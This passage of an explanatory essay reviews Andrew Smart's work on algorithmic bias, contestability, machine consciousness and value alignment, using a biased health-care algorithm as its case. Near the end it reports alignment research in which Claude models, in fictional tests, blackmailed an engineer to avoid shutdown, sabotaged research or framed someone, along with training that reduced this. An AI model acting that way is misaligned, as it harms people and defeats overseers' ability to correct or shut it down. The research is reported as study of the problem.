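for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. Here A is the protected attribute, such as race, X is everything else observed about the person, and U stands for background factors that the attribute does not affect. The arrow means that the analyst sets A to a given value in a causal model. To apply the test, the analyst estimates U from what is known about the person, changes A, recalculates everything that A influences and checks whether the prediction changes.

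Changing a race field and rerunning the health-care algorithm would reveal nothing, because the algorithm had no such field. In the full test, if the causal model assumes that a White patient with the same illnesses would have received more care, changing a patient's race to White also raises the patient's past costs and score, so the algorithm fails the test. The $1,801 difference is only a clue to the size of this effect, because it is an average difference between groups and doesn't measure what race causes.

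The test can also go wrong in health care. If racism makes some Black patients sicker, changing their race in the test also changes how sick they are. A counterfactually fair score must therefore ignore the additional illness, even though the programme exists to treat it. A variant called path-specific fairness avoids this by blocking only the causal paths that the analyst considers unfair, such as poor access to care.

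In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue more basically that social categories such as race often cannot be changed in the way the test requires, so the question may have no definite answer. If an analyst imagines a Black patient as White but changes only the entry in the hospital's records, the patient's past care stays the same. If the analyst also changes the patient's family history, neighbourhood and treatment by others, it is unclear which of the many possible lives to compare, or whether this is still the same patient.

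The best defence is that researchers can often ask a narrower question. Sendhil Mullainathan, who later co-wrote the hospital study, and Marianne Bertrand sent employers similar résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically White names received about 50% more callbacks. The experiment's question was well defined because it changed what employers believed about an applicant's race, not anyone's actual race. A similar experiment could test whether doctors treat patients differently, but it would not capture the effects of where people live or how previous generations were treated. Estimating those effects requires a causal model whose assumptions are open to challenge.

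### Whether to act on a reliable score

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) ask what justifies believing a model that nobody fully understands. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Their example is an expert bird-watcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but cannot explain exactly how. The expert's belief is justified, but a novice's correct guess is not. By the same reasoning, people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable model without knowing how it works.

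*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a true belief based on a reliable model may still not be knowledge, because a model that uses the wrong features can be right by luck. Durán (2025), by contrast, defends a form of reliabilism for algorithms in science and rejects the idea that justification must come from showing their inner workings.

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief but say that it can't justify high-stakes decisions about people. They argue that those affected must be able to contest the decision, and that someone must be accountable for it. Their main example is COMPAS, an algorithm that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. A prisoner can't give the model new information that might change the score, and a statistic about 10,000 prisoners doesn't explain why a particular one would be re-arrested. Smart and colleagues suggest surrounding such models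 with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

The health-care algorithm had a simpler fault, which reliabilism can identify without appealing to moral justification. Its scores were a reliable guide to cost but a poor one to need across racial groups, so doctors weren't justified in treating them as a measure of need.

People need a way to contest scores even when the scores are generally reliable. Suppose a hospital uses an accurate predictor of need, but one patient's earlier records are missing. That patient should be able to have the score corrected. The hospital would also have to tell patients about the decision, because someone who is never offered extra care may not know there was one to contest.

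Individual appeals would not have exposed the racial bias, which was visible only across thousands of patients. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes developers and decision-makers responsible for demonstrating reliability, since most people affected lack the statistical expertise to do so. It also treats reliability as something like a precondition for moral justification, because an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair.

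A moral wrapper needs more than a review by doctors who start from the model's misleading score. The hospital's doctors already reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised that share to 26.9%.

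### What interpreting the model leaves out

A standard interpretability tool could have shown that past costs strongly influenced a patient's score, but not why equally sick patients had different costs. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes adding a socio-structural explanation, which describes how social arrangements shaped the model's data and design.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it. Her paper was thoughtful and original, but that does not fully explain her grade, because under this rule it also had to be the best. Similarly, a patient's low score depends both on the model and on the conditions that determined how much care the patient received.

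Smart and Kasirzadeh claim only that social structures partly explain outputs in some domains. In discussing the health-care algorithm, they refer to exclusion, poor access and underinvestment in Black communities, but do not measure how much each contributes. The right remedy depends on which cause matters most, since better transport will not help much if the main problem is how doctors treat their patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite more specific evidence from a trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

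### Would a better target be enough?

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but gave each a different target. They then looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores:

| Target of prediction | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
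| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group and modestly reduced the ability to identify expensive patients. The developer also repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

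This is strong evidence that a better target can remove most of the bias in a score without changing how the model learns. Software may also help developers choose a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method on 1,024 patient records from this case and reports that it can identify the least biased of the three targets in the table from a small sample. But someone first has to think of the alternatives and collect data on them.

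A better measure of sickness, such as a count of recorded conditions, could still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The programme also rests on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from it, which a more accurate measure of sickness does not test. And selecting patients more fairly does not remove the barriers that kept some of them from getting care.

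Some projects have no better target. In co-authored research, Smart criticises attempts to predict protected attributes from photographs of people as a revival of physiognomy, the pseudoscience of judging people by their appearance. More accurate labels would not make such a project sound. Smart and his co-authors are right that some faults lie outside the model, but the health-care case also shows how much developers can repair once someone has found the right thing to measure.

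### Evaluating systems in use

Together, these papers make a case for sociotechnical evaluation, which tests a system along with the people and institutions that use it. For the health-care algorithm, evaluators would ask patients and doctors what the programme should achieve, compare the algorithm's scores with several measures of illness and check who enrolled. They would then follow patients to see whether the programme helped. STPA and the taxonomy of harms could help them identify what might go wrong.

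Two proposals from 2025 have similar aims. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, calls for measures that reflect performance in real use, regular revision of those measures, and institutions to set evaluation standards. Like the 2020 audit paper, it draws lessons from aerospace and other safety-critical industries. *Reality Check*, by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, puts more emphasis on effects that appear only over time, such as changes in people's behaviour or work, and calls for tests that observe people using AI in ordinary settings. Smart's joint papers focus more on an earlier stage, when a team decides what to predict and which categories to use.

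Benchmarks are still easier to repeat than any of these methods, and better for comparing models directly and checking whether a repair has worked. The researchers found the 84% reduction in the health-care algorithm's bias this way, by applying the same measure before and after changing the target. A hospital could run such a test on every new version of a model.

Wider evaluation is harder to repeat. Weidinger and colleagues note that case-by-case audits rarely scale, and Martin and colleagues leave open how a company with customers worldwide could carry out community modelling. A company might reserve the full process for systems that allocate care, credit or liberty, and repeat it when a system's use changes. It could then use routine benchmarks to monitor the problems the wider evaluation found.

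## Smart on machine consciousness, AI risk and value alignment

Before he co-wrote the papers on auditing, Smart published two popular books about the mind. In *Autopilot*, he argues that idleness makes people more creative because it frees the default mode network, a group of brain regions that becomes more active at rest. The network does seem to matter for creativity. Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, asked epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains to think of new uses for everyday objects. Electrically stimulating the network in nine of the patients made their ideas less original. This doesn't show that idleness helps, though. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation in Divergent and Convergent Creative*, describe an experiment in which people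 had better ideas after a break spent on an easy task, but not after sitting quietly. Later studies didn't find a benefit from the easy task either, and in their own study of 85 people, mind wandering had no significant effect on this kind of thinking. Carlyle (2016), in *Andrew Smart, Autopilot*, called the book "long on assertion but short on evidence", which seems fair.

### The Turing-Acid Test

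In *Beyond Zero and One* (2015), Smart asks whether a computer could trip on LSD. The argument, which Smart summarised in an essay for the website Motherboard, begins with computationalism, the view that the brain is a computer and the mind an algorithm. A simulation of a computation is itself a computation, so if computationalism is true, a computer running the right program would have a mind and experiences. LSD profoundly alters human experience by changing brain activity, so an artificial mind should be able to undergo something equivalent, or "it is not an artificial mind". Smart called this the Turing-Acid Test and proposed it as a harder version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation.

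Smart does not necessarily accept computationalism, the premise of the proposal. He told The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* column that computation is a useful model of how things behave, not an intrinsic property of brains or physics. The proposal works best as a challenge to people who accept the premise. If they think a program could have a human mind but find a tripping computer absurd, they have to explain what the program lacks. Smart suspected that many of them tacitly assumed a superintelligent machine would have no subjective point of view.

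The LSD test has practical problems. Smart's essay lists six features of the most intense psychedelic experiences, including a sense of unity, awe and difficulty in putting the experience into words. A language model that had learned from written accounts of LSD trips could describe all six without experiencing anything. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because LSD acts on serotonin receptors in the brain and a mind built differently might have nothing equivalent for it to act on. The test might then measure how closely a machine resembles a human brain rather than whether it is conscious. Smart himself warned that nobody understands human consciousness, or fully understands how LSD alters it.

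### Blind goals and empathy

Smart thought an unconscious machine was more dangerous than one that becomes conscious and turns evil, a common fear about AI. He told The Irish Times that an unconscious system might control hospitals or air traffic and cause massive destruction without malice, by blindly pursuing the goals people had given it. A system with human-like consciousness, he said, "might at least pause and think about human lives". He hoped consciousness would bring empathy and a reluctance to harm living things, and that psychedelic experiences might add a reverence for nature and other conscious beings.

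Smart conceded that giving a supercomputer LSD might not make it safer. A conscious machine might understand that people can suffer and still not care. He pointed out that the members of ISIS are conscious. According to Carlyle's *Andrew Smart, Beyond Zero and One* (2016), he also noted that Steve Jobs, who valued his own LSD experience highly, had "brutal capitalist instincts".

Philosophers use the term "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. In his Motherboard essay, Smart predicted that a zombie AI might far surpass humans in a restricted domain, such as planning the use of resources, but would fail at new problems outside it because it could not improvise without consciousness. Clegg, in *Beyond Zero and One – Andrew Smart*, objects that Smart's book does not justify its claim that a strong AI would have to be conscious, since most of the brain's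 activity is unconscious.

If current AI systems are not conscious, their results in 2026 count heavily against Smart's prediction. The same general-purpose models can discuss almost any subject, write software and prove conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to settle. The new proofs were not in the text the models learned from, and finding them takes something very like the improvisation he thought impossible. Smart could reply that the models learned from so much text that hardly anything lies outside their domain, but the proofs weaken that reply.

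Researchers dispute whether these systems are conscious. Agüera y Arcas, writing as a vice president at Google Research, suggested that learning complex sequences and interacting socially may be a sufficient basis for consciousness. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If current models are conscious, Smart's prediction could still be right, because the systems that succeeded would not be zombies. But if their success is the only evidence that they are conscious, no result could refute the prediction. A fair test needs an independent way to detect consciousness.

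### What one comparison records

Smart had hoped that a conscious AI would value what humans value. In August 2026 he and five co-authors examined what AI researchers mean by human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The question matters for auditing because an auditor cannot check a system against an unstated standard. Smart and his co-authors report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that its training method was value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated that method.

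Most of the 94 papers rely on preferences. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his elderly father into a care home. Answer A gives more weight to the father's wish to stay in his own house, and answer B gives more weight to the son's exhaustion. A rater reads both and picks A. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A standard formula converts the scores into the probability that a rater will choose A:

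P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the formula fits best when A's score is about one point higher than B's. The developers then adjust the chatbot so it tends to produce answers with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation, a more recent method, learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

The scores show that A won, and by how much, but not why. Some raters may have felt that children owe this to their parents, while others may have just thought A was better written. The 27 who chose B may have had a different idea of family duty. With a single score for each answer, a developer cannot distinguish their considered disagreement from careless mistakes.

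Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this general approach preferentist. Preferentism is the assumption that preferences represent human values well enough to be the target of alignment. They divide the approach into four claims and challenge all of them:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.
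- An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

One difficulty is working out what people want from what they do. A more general version of the formula is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where c is a choice, E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. When β is zero, the choices are random. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves the probabilities unchanged. So a man who wants his father to be happy and usually chooses well would behave exactly like a man who wants his father to be miserable and usually chooses badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. People reject the absurd explanation because of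 what they already know about one another, which the choices alone do not contain.

### What the review found

Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, each cited more than 1,000 times. They retrieved 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions, such as whether it defined values and whether it identified the people whose values it meant.

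They found that 79% of the papers did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences in their place, 87% used utility maximisation and 91% named no group whose values the AI should follow. In one of the seed papers, the researchers were more candid, writing that they had aligned a version of GPT-3 with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not with broader human values.

Smart and colleagues argue that researchers who optimise preferences commit themselves to monism, usually without saying so. Monism is the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains the value of everything else. Pluralists believe that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are each good in themselves. This part of the argument goes too far, because a pluralist who cares about both his father's independence and his own health may still be able to say which outcome would be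 better overall. If his rankings are complete and meet a few conditions of consistency, a utility function can represent them. It cannot represent a case in which neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good, which is the narrower and stronger objection that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make.

The review also distinguishes thin and thick accounts of values. A thin account treats a value as something to calculate with, such as the score of answer A. A thick account describes what the value means to people in a particular society. In the care home example, it might cover what a son owes his father in that society, who else would usually help and whether moving a parent into a home is considered shameful. Smart and colleagues classified 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick.

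Smart and colleagues call another trend "alignment without humans". Some researchers consider people too unreliable, expensive or slow as a source of information about their own preferences, so they have language models rate answers or simulate people instead. Smart and colleagues worry that this could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values built into AI.

### How reliable the figures are

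All four seed papers are about learning from human feedback or training an assistant, and three have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles. Researchers who cite them are likely to use preference data too. The 82% therefore describes one important tradition within alignment research, not the whole field. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising because utility maximisation is inherent in learning from human feedback.

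The annotators also disagreed more than the paper's text suggests. The text gives their average agreement as around 85%, but the 15 rows of the paper's table average about 70%. The annotators discussed and settled some of their disagreements, which might explain the difference, but the paper does not include this explanation. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest score in the table is 0.428, below the 0.67 that a common rule of thumb requires even for tentative conclusions.

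| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.269 |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.373 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.428 |
| Names no group whose values count | 91% | 80.1% | 0.219 |
| Does not define values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.247 |
| Gives a thin account of values | 66% | 52.8% | 0.073 |
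| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.204 |

Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. Two annotators who each said "yes" to a random 90% of the papers would agree 82% of the time, so even 89% agreement produces a low alpha. The finding about preferences is probably broadly right, because only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead, and errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The figures for thin and static values deserve much less confidence.

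Smart and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for how many papers stated the number of people who rated the answers. They report that 29 of the 94 papers did, but that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. Even if all 94 had used human raters, that percentage would leave only about 22 that gave a number. The paper's charts pool all the annotators' responses, so some percentages may count responses rather than papers.

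### Training on principles

A good practical defence of preference methods is that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't write a rule for good answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that economics has been extremely successful in assuming that people maximise their preferences. They think learning a reward from people's choices can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A developer who wants clearer summaries, for example, may not need a theory of human values.

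Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training on human feedback about chats was sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat, but no longer sufficient when the models acted on their own with software tools. In tests using fictional scenarios, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

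Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%, and choosing the examples with the company's preference model worked even less well. When the examples included more of the ethical reasoning behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their dilemmas but faced none itself, reduced the rate to about 1%.

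These results support the critics of preferentism, since the model learned something from the reasons for a choice that it did not learn from the choice alone. They also suggest that the review, whose sample ends in 2024, may understate the role of principles in current training. The principles in this case came from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have.

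Training on principles does not settle whose principles they should be. Anthropic published the constitution, which lists several Claude models among its authors. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the advice conversations and then revise its answers to fit the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. So one of the most successful alternatives to preference training is close to what Smart and his co-authors call alignment without humans. The tests measured whether Claude behaved well by Anthropic's standards, but could not show whether the people affected by Claude would accept those standards.

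Smart and colleagues recommend drawing on anthropology, which studies values within particular societies, but do not propose a training method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more specific proposal, which is to align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also asks for whom a system is aligned. His framework comes from economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. He counts a system's developers, its users and the people it affects as possible principals. In the care home example, these would include the father, who is not part of the conversation. Smart and colleagues blame economic theory for narrowing researchers' idea of values, but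 LaCroix's work shows that researchers can use an economic framework to ask whose interests count.

### The dispute over existential risk

Many alignment researchers want to prevent a catastrophe in which AI escapes human control. Smart and colleagues say it is contested whether aligning AI with human values would prevent one. They argue that the pressure to solve alignment leads researchers to put off asking whose values they mean. They also think presenting AI as a danger to human survival helps its developers evade accountability, because AI's harms result from ordinary decisions about design, data and release.

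One answer, which the review quotes, comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that researchers can align a superhuman AI well enough to avoid the worst catastrophes without first settling what human values are. This is a reasonable reply about extinction, since people who disagree about care homes can still agree that AI should not kill everyone. But it does not help a company decide what its chatbot should tell the son.

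Researchers also disagree about how well developers understand their own systems. Smart and colleagues endorse the view that designers know how neural networks function because they built them, and that claiming otherwise is mysticism. But a developer can know every step of a network's arithmetic without knowing what the network has learned to do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, says in a conversation with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that AI is harder to control than traditional software. Smart's earlier joint work is closer to Soares's view. In the 2020 audit paper, Smart and his co-authors acknowledge that developers can rarely connect a particular model weight to a requirement, and the paper on reliabilism is about models that nobody fully understands.

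The blackmail tests partly support both sides. Nobody at Anthropic intended the behaviour, and surprises like this worry Soares. But Kutasov and colleagues attribute it largely to gaps in the company's safety training, which left Claude to fall back on what it had learned earlier, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AI. That makes the behaviour a result of a developer's decisions, as Smart and his co-authors would expect.

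Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. He thinks carrying out safety work within the competing constraints of an AI company is harder than working out what needs doing. The ethics staff in Smart's interview study said much the same about their own jobs.
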